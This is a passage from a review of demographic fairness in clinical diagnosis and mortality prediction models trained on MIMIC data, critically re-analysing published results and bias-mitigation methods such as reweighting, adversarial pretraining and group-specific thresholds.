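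The comparison between ethnic groups is a weak test, however. If the test set has the same ethnic mix as the training set, it contains about 67 summaries for Hispanic patients and 45 for Asian patients, so the lack of a significant result does not rule out a real difference of several points. Scores were slightly higher for Black patients than for White patients, although Black patients had only a seventh as many training summaries.

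### Fifty-seven tasks with a frozen encoder

Zhang and colleagues tested the encoder they had pretrained on MIMIC-III notes by keeping its weights fixed and training a small neural network on its vectors for each of 57 yes-or-no tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital. The others covered 25 diagnosis groups and three broad categories (any acute, any chronic and any disease), each predicted once from the first note alone and once from all the notes, including the discharge summary. Each network also received the patient's age and three scores for severity of illness. For each task, they chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the validation set and applied it to all patients.

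They compared men with women and English speakers with everyone else. For ethnicity and insurance, they compared each group with the group that differed from it most, which makes chance findings more likely. They then counted the gaps that were significant at the 5% level, before and after correcting for the number of tests. With 57 tests, about three gaps would be significant by chance before correction.

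| Group | Significant recall gaps | Gaps favouring the group | Gaps after correction | Gaps favouring the group after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 8 | 6 | Unclear |
| English speakers | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| White | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Asian | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Other ethnicity | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Medicare | 33 | 28 | 35 | 29 |
| Private insurance | 15 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
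| Medicaid | 20 | 4 | 19 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the recall gaps favour the majority group, except for language. The insurance results support this most clearly, since Medicare patients make up 56% of the total and had higher recall in most of the tasks with a gap. The ethnicity results support it less well, because no gap remained for White patients after correction, and the gaps for Asian patients, the smallest named group, were favourable about as often as unfavourable.

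The evidence that diagnosis is more accurate for either language group is thin. Five of the seven gaps favoured patients who did not speak English, who made up about 16% of the records, but the only gap that remained significant after correction favoured English speakers. The five gaps are surprising because Amiri and colleagues found fewer passages defining a medical problem in the discharge summaries of patients with limited English, which should make their diagnoses harder to find.

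The direction of the gender gaps is uncertain too. In the corrected table, 30% of the six remaining gaps favour men, which is impossible (two of six would be 33%). The table also shows more significant gaps for Medicare than the uncorrected one, although a correction can only remove findings. The corrected table must therefore contain errors or come from a somewhat different test.

Parity and specificity help explain the insurance gaps. The model flagged Medicare patients more often in 47 of the 51 tasks with a significant parity gap, and their specificity was lower in 45 of the 48 with a significant specificity gap. For privately insured patients, nearly every gap was in the opposite direction. Hispanic patients had lower recall in all seven tasks with a recall gap and higher specificity in all 20 with a specificity gap. These groups differ mainly in how readily the model flags them, and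 much of that difference probably comes from age, which was a direct input to the network.

Before correction, Black patients had lower recall (more missed cases) in four of five tasks and lower specificity (more false alarms) in nine of 11. Women had lower recall in eight of 13 tasks and lower specificity in 16 of 20. A single change of cut-off would not fix both kinds of error, although they may occur in different tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that women may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, which make each illness harder to recognise, but they did not test this.

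### Results from MIMIC-IV

A larger study used MIMIC-IV, where even small groups have many patients. In *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024) converted older ICD-9 codes to ICD-10, the next revision, and trained three pretrained models to predict the 100 most frequent diagnosis codes from 331,794 discharge summaries. (This is a different Jones from the one who led the study of medical images.) The data cover the whole hospital and its emergency department, so the patients are younger and less ill than those in MIMIC-III.

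The best model was Clinical Longformer, with a micro-F1 of 70.8%, compared with 60.4% for GatorTron and 55.9% for ClinicalBERT. It could read 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) of each summary, while the other two read only 512. These are its results by age, where an exact match means that the model predicted all of a patient's codes correctly and no others:

| Age | Share of test data | Exact match | Recall | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
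|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 7.5% | 30.9% | 36.5% | 59.2% | 49.2% | 0.970 |
| 30–49 | 20.1% | 21.1% | 50.0% | 66.3% | 59.0% | 0.969 |
| 50–69 | 40.1% | 10.7% | 61.9% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 0.964 |
| 70–89 | 29.1% | 6.9% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 60.2% | 0.963 |
| 90 and over | 3.3% | 5.3% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 57.4% | 0.961 |

Recall varied much more by age than by any other characteristic. Jones and colleagues added up how far each group's score was from the overall score. For recall, the total was 54.5 points for age, 17.4 for insurance, 13.6 for ethnicity and 0.5 for gender.

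#### Exact matches and recall in the youngest patients

The youngest patients had the most exact matches and the lowest recall. Jones and colleagues attribute the exact matches to the small number of codes that young patients tend to have. If 30% of young patients had none of the 100 codes, a model that predicted no codes for anyone would match those 30% exactly, with a recall of zero. If an older patient had eight codes and the model found only seven, recall would be 88%, but the patient would not count as an exact match.

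Patients without codes may also explain much of the low recall. If the youngest group's recall of 36.5% were pooled across patients, its micro-F1 could not exceed 53.5% even if every prediction were correct, but the reported micro-F1 is 59.2%. The recall in the table must therefore be an average of each patient's recall. Common evaluation software gives a patient with no codes a recall of zero. If 40% of the youngest patients had no codes on the list, and the model found 61% of the codes for each of the others, average recall would be 0.6 × 61%, or 36.6%.

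In that case, the same patients would raise the exact-match score and lower recall, even though the model was right about them. The lower micro-F1 shows that some difference remains when the codes are pooled. But the youngest group had the highest AUROC of any age group in all three models. The paper's text incorrectly describes this AUROC as the lowest. The models therefore ranked young patients' codes well, so the low recall is poor evidence that they handled these patients' notes less well.

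#### Ethnicity, age and number of codes

Clinical Longformer's average recall was 61.1% for White patients and 57.6% for Hispanic patients. The Hispanic patients were younger, with a median age of 52 compared with 63 for White patients. Weighting the recall for each age group by each ethnic group's age distribution shows how large a gap age alone would produce. The average number of codes in the table combines the paper's separate figures for men and women.

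| Ethnicity | Recall expected from age | Actual recall | Average number of codes | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 61.3% | 61.1% | 5.9 | 70.8% |
| Black | 58.6% | 61.6% | 5.9 | 71.4% |
| Hispanic | 56.6% | 57.6% | 5.2 | 71.0% |
| Asian | 59.3% | 55.7% | 4.4 | 70.5% |
| Other or not reported | 59.4% | 56.1% | 5.5 | 69.2% |

Age more than accounts for the gap between Hispanic and White patients, but not for the low recall in Asian patients or the relatively high recall in Black patients. The number of codes matches the differences in recall better than age does. Black and White patients had the most codes and the highest recall, while Asian patients had the fewest codes and the lowest recall. This comparison covers only five groups, but it is consistent with the idea that patients with no codes lower the average.

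Micro-F1 pools all the codes and does not give such patients a score of zero. The micro-F1 scores of the four named ethnic groups were within one point of one another.

### Predicting deaths

Hospitals record deaths far more reliably than diseases, so coding errors cannot explain a difference between groups in how accurately a model predicts death in hospital. Each patient also has only one outcome, so differences in the number of codes per patient do not complicate the comparison. However, these results do not show how well a model assigns diagnosis codes.

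Röösli and colleagues retested the mortality benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues, which uses measurements from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They then tested the same model at Stanford before retraining it on Stanford data.

| Training and test data | AUROC | Accuracy | Share of deaths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on MIMIC-III | 0.861 | 89.6% | 25.5% |
| Trained on MIMIC-III, tested at Stanford | 0.827 | 90.7% | 18.6% |
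| Trained and tested at Stanford | 0.872 | 91.2% | 18.4% |

Because most patients survive, a model can be about 90% accurate and still miss three quarters of the deaths. Accuracy was slightly higher at Stanford, although the model identified a smaller share of the deaths there.

Röösli and colleagues compared groups by AUROC and by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision at every level of recall. A higher death rate tends to raise AUPRC, so they attributed a gap to unfairness only if the groups had similar death rates or the group that did worse had the higher death rate. By this rule, predictions in MIMIC-III were unfairly worse for Medicaid patients than for privately insured patients (death rates of 8.5% and 8.3%) and for Black patients than for White patients (9.7% and 11.3%).

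The gap for Medicaid patients disappeared when the researchers tested the same model at Stanford, but returned after they retrained it. The gap for Black patients appeared in all three tests and was widest after retraining. But Stanford's whole cohort included only 354 intensive-care stays by Black patients, about 33 of which ended in death, and the test after retraining used only some of those stays. The fact that the gap appeared at both hospitals is better evidence of a disparity than its size at either one.

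Small numbers are also a problem in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022). The study used the same MIMIC-III benchmark as Röösli and colleagues and a similar model, also with an AUROC of 0.86, but its model found 60.9% of the deaths. Recall differed mainly because Afrose, Song and colleagues tuned the cut-off, while Röösli and colleagues flagged only patients with a predicted risk above 50%. Recall figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used comparable cut-offs.

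In a preprint of the study, Afrose and colleagues report that the model predicted 50% of the deaths among Black patients and 83% among Hispanic patients. The training set had 14,681 stays, which leaves about 6,500 for validation and testing. If half of those were used for testing, the test set had about 30 deaths among Black patients and about eight among Hispanic patients. The 83% could then be five of six deaths, and chance could easily produce a difference this large.

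The same model's precision was only 9% for patients under 30, compared with 40% overall. Few young patients die, so false alarms easily outnumber deaths, even if the model is no worse at recognising which young patients are at risk.

In *MIMIC-IF*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021) tested several models on 43,005 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV and judged them all generally fair. AUROC tended to be lower in groups with higher death rates. Röösli and colleagues had found lower scores for Black patients despite a lower death rate, so the two studies disagree on how scores relate to death rates as well as on how large a gap is acceptable.

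Groups with similar average error rates can also have very different rates for particular illnesses. Chen and colleagues sorted the notes of MIMIC-III patients by topic and compared errors in predicting mortality within each topic. Error rates across ethnic groups ranged from 12% to 30% for cancer patients and from 5% to 20% for heart patients. For many other topics, the rates were consistent across groups. Some of these extremes must be due to chance, because the smallest ethnic groups have very few patients with each illness.

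### Group size, label distance and number of codes

Shim and colleagues expected predictions to be more accurate for groups with more training examples. Across their 16 groups, the correlation between group size and sample F1 was 0.43 (p = 0.09). Jones and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 with macro-F1 (p = 0.16). Neither result is significant, but 16 data points are too few to rule out a real relationship. The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.8.

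Results for individual groups show more clearly that a group's size does not determine accuracy on its own. In Shim and colleagues' study, patients aged 90 and over made up 5.3% of the training data and had the highest sample F1, while those aged 18 to 29 made up 3.7% and had the lowest.

Label distance appeared to explain much more of the difference in accuracy than group size did. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.95 in Shim and colleagues and −0.97 in Jones and colleagues, so groups with more unusual diagnoses tended to have lower scores. Both teams conclude that similarity to the rest of the data matters more than a group's size.

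This conclusion is weaker than the correlations suggest, because the groups overlap. Every patient belongs to one group for gender, one for age, one for ethnicity and one for insurance, so the points are not independent. Medicare patients, for example, are largely the older patients counted again. Recalculating the correlations from the published tables shows how much depends on age:

| Groups included | Shim and colleagues, sample F1 | Jones and colleagues, macro-F1 |
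|---|---|---|
| All | −0.95 | −0.97 |
| Without ages 18–29 | −0.92 | −0.77 |
| Without any age group | −0.86 | −0.54 |
| Without age or insurance groups | −0.65 | −0.05 |

In MIMIC-IV, the relationship disappears when the age and insurance groups are excluded. In MIMIC-III 50, a correlation of −0.65 remains, but it becomes slightly positive when Hispanic patients are also excluded.

Jones and colleagues also calculated the correlation for combined groups. For the ten combinations of ethnicity and gender, the correlation with macro-F1 was −0.61 but not significant (p = 0.06), and the correlation with micro-F1 was positive. For combinations of ethnicity and insurance, the correlation with macro-F1 was significant, at −0.71 (p = 0.003), but here too insurance is related to age. Some of these groups are also tiny, such as Asian patients with Medicaid, who make up 0.5% of the data.

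The number of codes per patient offers a simpler explanation for much of the pattern in MIMIC-III 50. Patients with few codes tend to have a high label distance and a low sample F1. Suppose a model finds 60% of the codes that are present and wrongly predicts 4% of those that are absent. For a patient with three of the 50 codes, it will predict about 1.8 codes correctly and 1.9 wrongly, for an F1 of roughly 0.54. For a patient with ten codes, it will predict six correctly and 1.6 wrongly, for an F1 of about 0.68.

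The model recognises each code equally well in both patients, but their scores differ by 14 points. The gap between the youngest adults and the oldest patients in MIMIC-III 50 is 17 points. Since the number of codes rises with age, a large part of that gap could come from the effect of code count on the score.

Jones and colleagues avoided half of this problem. They averaged the codes of a whole group before calculating its distance, so a group with fewer codes in the same proportions would have a distance of zero. But macro-F1 is still linked to distance, because it weights every code equally and F1 is lower for rare codes. With a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%, F1 is 0.73 for a code that 20% of the group have and 0.46 for one that 1% have. Many codes that are common in the whole dataset are rare in the young, which both raises the group's label distance and lowers its macro-F1.

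The number of codes therefore explains the differences between age groups better than label distance does, and insurance type largely depends on age. Label distance may still have a separate effect, but neither study compared patients with the same number of codes. Group size explains little of the variation in average scores, though it largely determines how certain each score is. Number of codes, label distance and group size don't explain why mortality predictions are worse for Black patients. Mortality prediction doesn't involve codes, and Röösli and colleagues found no such gap for Hispanic or Asian patients, whose groups in MIMIC-III are smaller.

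## Attempts to reduce inherited imbalance

Developers can try to reduce inherited differences by changing the training data, the training process or the way a hospital uses the finished model. Most tests of these methods on MIMIC data use models that predict deaths, so they provide only indirect evidence about diagnosis models. The main exception is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on pretraining.

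### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting makes some training examples count more in the loss. Resampling copies some examples or leaves others out. Either method can balance the sizes of the groups or the diagnosis rates within them, but balancing only the sizes can leave the differences in diagnosis rates unchanged.

Suppose a training set has 9,000 admissions from group A, of which 900 (10%) have a code, and 1,000 from group B, of which 50 (5%) have it. These rates match the earlier example. The table shows what a well-trained model would predict for a patient whose symptoms have a likelihood ratio of 6.

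| Training data | Group B admissions, weighted | Group B rate | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Model that ignores group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 24% | 39% |
| Group sizes balanced | 9,000 | 5% | 40% | 24% | 33% |
| Diagnosis rates balanced | 1,056 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Both balanced | 9,000 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Developers can balance the group sizes by giving every record from group B a weight of 9, but the group's rate stays at 5%, so a model that can identify the group still predicts 24%. They can instead balance the rates by giving group B's 50 cases a weight of 2.11 and leaving its other records unchanged. This raises the prediction for group B to 40%, which is 16 points too high if the recorded rates were correct. Balancing both sizes and rates would give each of the 50 cases a weight of 18, so the model would learn a lot from the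 peculiarities of a few patients.

In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) balanced only the group sizes. They trained a network on 17,883 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV to predict deaths, froze it, and replaced its classifier with one trained on an equal number of stays for each of 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The smallest combination had nine patients in the test set of 4,400. If it was equally rare in the training data, each combination supplied about 37 stays, or about 1,100 in total.

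The share of surviving patients that the model wrongly flagged fell from about 31% to 23% for Medicare patients and from 23% to 18% for the other two insurance groups. Recall stayed at around 80% or higher. However, the researchers did not train the same new classifier on an unbalanced sample, so something other than balancing may explain the improvement. The model also still wrongly flagged 28% of survivors of "Other" ethnicity, compared with 21% of White survivors.

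In the same study, ordinary reweighting nearly eliminated false alarms, but the model predicted only about 15% to 45% of deaths, depending on the ethnic group, compared with 70% to 96% for the other methods. Its accuracy was still high because 89% of the test patients survived. Its AUROC was also high, so with a lower cut-off it would probably have predicted many of the deaths it missed.

### Copying deaths from one group

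Afrose and colleagues at Virginia Tech raised the proportion of deaths in the training data for one group at a time, such as Black patients. They did this by adding up to 19 copies of the MIMIC-III record of each patient in the group who had died. They trained a model on each version of the data and chose the one that performed best for that group. If one in ten of the Black patients had died, 19 extra copies of each of those patients' records would raise the proportion of deaths in the group's data from 10% to about 69%.

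The researchers report that recall rose by 163% for Black patients, 75% for Asian patients and 200% for patients under 30. They measured these gains against a model that had a separate cut-off for each group, which worked badly for small groups. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, a 163% rise means that this model's recall for Black patients was 38% or less. The original model, which used one cut-off for everyone, found 50% of Black patients' deaths, so recall could at most have doubled compared with that model.

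For Hispanic and Asian patients, the model trained with extra Black deaths had higher recall than the models trained with extra deaths from their own groups. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having more deaths in the data, which makes a model predict death more readily. Still, targeting a group seemed to narrow the gaps in recall between groups. The ratio between the highest and lowest recall of any racial group was at least 10% lower than with any of eight standard sampling methods.

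The researchers warn that their method can reduce a model's overall performance. Training on Black patients alone gave worse results on almost every measure. On a separate set of cancer records, giving the chosen cases extra weight instead of copying them barely helped, raising recall for Asian patients with breast cancer from 61.7% to 62.8%.

### Synthetic patients

MedEqualizer, a method by Salarian and colleagues, adds artificial records to MIMIC-III. It finds combinations of gender, race and age with fewer than 150 patients and generates enough records to bring each up to 150. One filter discards records that do not resemble the real data, and another rejects a batch if a classifier can easily distinguish it from real records.

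The researchers trained three generators on the enlarged dataset and counted the subgroups whose share of the output was within roughly 10% of their share in MIMIC-III. The count rose from 31 to 44 for one generator, from 22 to 31 for another, and from 25 to either 38 or 47 for the third (the paper gives both figures).

This tests how well synthetic data reproduce MIMIC-III's proportions, so a generator with a perfect score would produce a dataset that was still about 71% White. The researchers left the effect on prediction models for future work, and their records describe disease in only four categories (cancer, heart failure, both or neither). The synthetic records are also based on patterns in the real ones, so if coders often left out heart failure for one group, the synthetic records would tend to lack it too.

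### Adversarial pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove gender from the encoder before it saw any diagnosis labels. They repeated their pretraining on MIMIC-III notes with an extra network, called an adversary, that tries to predict the patient's gender from the encoder's vector. The adversary learns to predict gender better, while the encoder learns to make this harder. In simplified form, the encoder minimises

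$$L_{\text{encoder}} = L_{\text{text}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{adversary}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $L_{\text{adversary}}$ is the adversary's loss, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. They used $\lambda = 1$, then froze the encoder and repeated their 57 prediction tasks.

| | Ordinary pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women | 13 | 9 |
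| Tasks with a significant parity gap | 25 | 25 |
| Tasks with a significant specificity gap | 20 | 20 |
| AUROC for predicting gender from the encoder | 0.917 | 0.867 |

The method barely affected accuracy, changing the average AUROC by less than 0.1 percentage points across the 28 diagnosis tasks that used all the notes. But it also had little benefit. The number of recall gaps fell by only four, and this drop could be partly chance.

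After training, the adversary could not reliably predict gender from the encoder's vectors, but a new classifier still could. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the adversary was too small to detect everything that a model as large as BERT encodes. Ahsan and Wallace had a similar problem with Gemma 2, where switching off the features linked to race left most of the racial differences in place.

Results for other characteristics were mixed. Without correction for multiple tests, the number of significant recall gaps fell from 20 to 16 for Medicaid patients, but all 16 were unfavourable to them. For Black patients, the number rose from five to seven. Five of the seven favoured them, compared with one of the original five, so the training seems to have reversed some gaps instead of closing them. The paper's headings for corrected and uncorrected results are reversed in two of the tables for these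 results.

### Fairness penalties and multimodal models

Developers can also add a penalty for unequal errors to the training loss. Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, did this for a multimodal model, which combines several types of data. Theirs used demographics, clinical measurements and notes from 33,721 MIMIC-III patients. For each group $s$, they calculated

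$$d_s = \frac{e_s - e}{\max(e,\, 1-e)}$$

where $e_s$ is the group's error rate and $e$ is the overall error rate. If the overall rate is 10% and a group's rate is 13%, $d_s$ is 0.03 / 0.9, or 3.3%. The penalty combines the squares of these values, so that positive and negative differences do not cancel out. The model also gives more weight to whichever type of data produces more even error rates.

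These results are for predicting death in intensive care. The gap is the average difference between groups in recall and false-positive rate, across age, ethnicity and insurance.

| Method | AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics removed from the input | 0.90 | 5.8% |
| Adversarial training | 0.93 | 9.9% |
| Three types of data weighted equally | 0.93 | 6.9% |
| FAME | 0.94 | 4.3% |

FAME had the best score on both measures, but there are reasons to doubt these results. Its two main components, tested separately, gave gaps of 7.0% and 15.5%, both larger than the gap with equal weighting, so it is unclear why combining them should work so well. The model also predicted long hospital stays with an AUROC of 1.00 from the first 24 hours of data. A perfect score is implausible here and probably means the input contained information about the answer.

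*FairSSL* (Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues, 2026) changed how a multimodal model learns before it receives labels. The method encourages the vectors from two types of data to agree, both for the same patient and across patients. For MIMIC-III, the researchers had only one table of measurements, so they split its columns in half and treated each half as a separate type of data.

Cheong and colleagues compared predictions of death for men and women and combined four fairness measures into a score, where 1 means no difference. The best version of FairSSL scored 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the method it builds on and 0.94 for an existing alternative. Its F1 was 0.27, the highest of the methods they tried. But about 19% of the patients died, so flagging every patient would give a higher F1, about 0.32. Equal treatment by a model this weak has little value, and Cheong and colleagues call the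 improvement on MIMIC-III minimal.

UHN's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, a summary of a 2026 study by researchers in Toronto, reports that adding fairness rules to models that read clinical notes reduced bias in some but made others less accurate.

### Group-specific thresholds

A hospital can use a different cut-off for each group without changing the model. In the example of groups A and B, lowering group B's cut-off from 30% to 17% would make the required strength of evidence the same in both groups. If evidence that strong is equally common among true cases in both groups, the model would then find the same share of each group's cases. The lower cut-off would also cause more false alarms in group B.

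A good cut-off is hard to choose for a small group. When Afrose and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each group in MIMIC-III, precision and recall changed by less than 10 points in the larger groups, but performance fell in smaller groups, such as patients under 30. Some groups had only a couple of hundred patients in the validation data, so the cut-off that worked best for those patients often worked poorly for the test patients.

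### Recalibration to local disease rates

A hospital may treat patients whose disease rates differ from those in MIMIC-III. If the symptoms are equally informative in both places, it can correct the predicted odds with Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{r_{\text{local}}/(1-r_{\text{local}})}{r_{\text{train}}/(1-r_{\text{train}})}$$

Here $r_{\text{train}}$ is the group's rate in the training data and $r_{\text{local}}$ is its rate at the new hospital. If group B's rate was 5% in training and is 8% locally, the odds rise by a factor of 1.65, and a prediction of 24% becomes 34%, which crosses the 30% cut-off.

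Other forms of recalibration do not have this effect. Al Noman and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which divides every patient's log-odds by the same number. This keeps each predicted probability on the same side of 50%, the cut-off they used, so temperature scaling could not change which patients the model flagged.

The formula requires an accurate local rate. If the hospital takes that rate from its own billing codes, it will adjust the model to its own under-coding. Afrose and colleagues found that calibrating a model separately for each group made little difference for most groups but significantly lowered recall for several small ones, including Black and Asian patients. Retraining on local data is a more thorough alternative, but it did not remove the gap between Black and White patients when Röösli and colleagues tried it at Stanford.

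### Case-based prompting

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* describes a method that changes only a language model's prompt. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to predict deaths in MIMIC-IV. They collected about 400 patients whose outcomes it had predicted wrongly, then added the most similar of these cases, with the correct outcome, to the prompt for each new patient. For about 30% of new patients, no case was similar enough, so the model received the ordinary prompt.

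AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.873. The next table shows the share of deaths that the model missed in each group.

| Group | Basic prompt | With a past case |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 25.9% |
| Women | 22.3% | 25.6% |
| White | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Black | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| Asian | 24.3% | 22.2% |
| Age 18–59 | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Age 60 and over | 32.3% | 29.6% |

The gaps between men and women and between White and Black patients almost disappeared. But the gap between White and Black patients narrowed because the model missed more deaths among Black patients, while its results for White patients barely changed. The gap between White and Asian patients grew from 0.8 to 3.1 points, an increase equivalent to less than one death, since the test set had only about 22 deaths among Asian patients.

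The paper also reports that overall recall rose from 72.5% to 85.0%, but if the model missed about 26% of deaths among both men and women, overall recall should be about 74%. Either one of the tables contains an error or the two are based on different cut-offs.

Telling the model not to rely on age, sex or ethnicity worked less well. AUROC fell to 0.791, and the gap between White and Black patients widened from 5.8 to 7.4 points.

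### The argument over equal prediction rates

Some of these methods push a model towards flagging the same share of every group. If adversarial training worked perfectly, the encoder's output would contain no information about gender, and a classifier using only that output would flag men and women equally often. Zhang and colleagues consider equal rates a problematic goal in healthcare, because a disease can really be more common in one group.

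Suppose that 10% of group A and 5% of group B have a disease, and a hospital requires its model to flag 7.5% of each group. For every 1,000 patients in each group, even a model that ranks patients perfectly will miss 25 of the 100 sick patients in group A and flag 25 healthy patients in group B.

Equalising error rates instead of prediction rates avoids this problem, but Al Noman and colleagues note that when a condition's rate differs between groups, a model generally cannot be calibrated and have equal error rates at the same time. Equal precision can also conflict with equal error rates. Suppose 10% of group A and 5% of group B have the condition, and the model finds 60% of the cases in each group, with half of its flags correct. For every 1,000 patients in each group, it then wrongly flags 60 of the 900 healthy people in group A (6.7%) and 30 of the 950 in group B (3.2%).

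The argument for correction is that recorded rates can differ from disease rates. If 10% of both groups have a disease but half of group B's cases lack a code, an accurate model should still predict the disease at the same rate in both groups. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated billing codes as correct and that the codes may contain errors or biases.

This reply justifies correcting for the missing cases, which may require a much smaller change than making the rates equal. Even if the hospital coded every man's case of coronary atherosclerosis, 32% of women's cases would have to lack a code for men and women in MIMIC-III to have the same true rate. Missing codes could plausibly explain part of the gap in recorded rates, but the hospital's many male heart-surgery patients also explain some of it, so forcing equal rates would probably overcorrect.

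### Diagnoses that were never coded

Reweighting cannot identify which patients without a code were sick. In the earlier example, group B has 100 sick patients in every 1,000, and coders omitted the code for half of them at random. A patient in this group whose symptoms have a likelihood ratio of 6 for the disease has a true probability of 40% of having it.

| Change to the training data | Prediction for the patient in group B |
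|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Group sizes balanced | 20% |
| Diagnosis rates balanced | 35% |
| Missing codes added | 40% |

Balancing the rates helps, but the prediction is still too low because the 50 uncoded patients remain in the data as negative examples. The developers would also have to know that the true rate was 10%, which they cannot determine from the codes alone.

The result is worse if the omissions are not random. Suppose clinicians recognise a disease in women who have chest pain but miss it in women who have only fatigue. The training data then contain no positive examples of women with fatigue alone, so there are none to reweight. Giving more weight to the women whose diagnosis was coded would only strengthen the link between chest pain and the disease. Afrose and colleagues say that their method assumes data errors are equally common in every group and cannot correct for underdiagnosis.

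Correcting the labels requires other evidence about each patient, such as notes or laboratory results. If no clinician recorded the diagnosis or ordered the relevant test, it may be impossible to recover the diagnosis from MIMIC-III.
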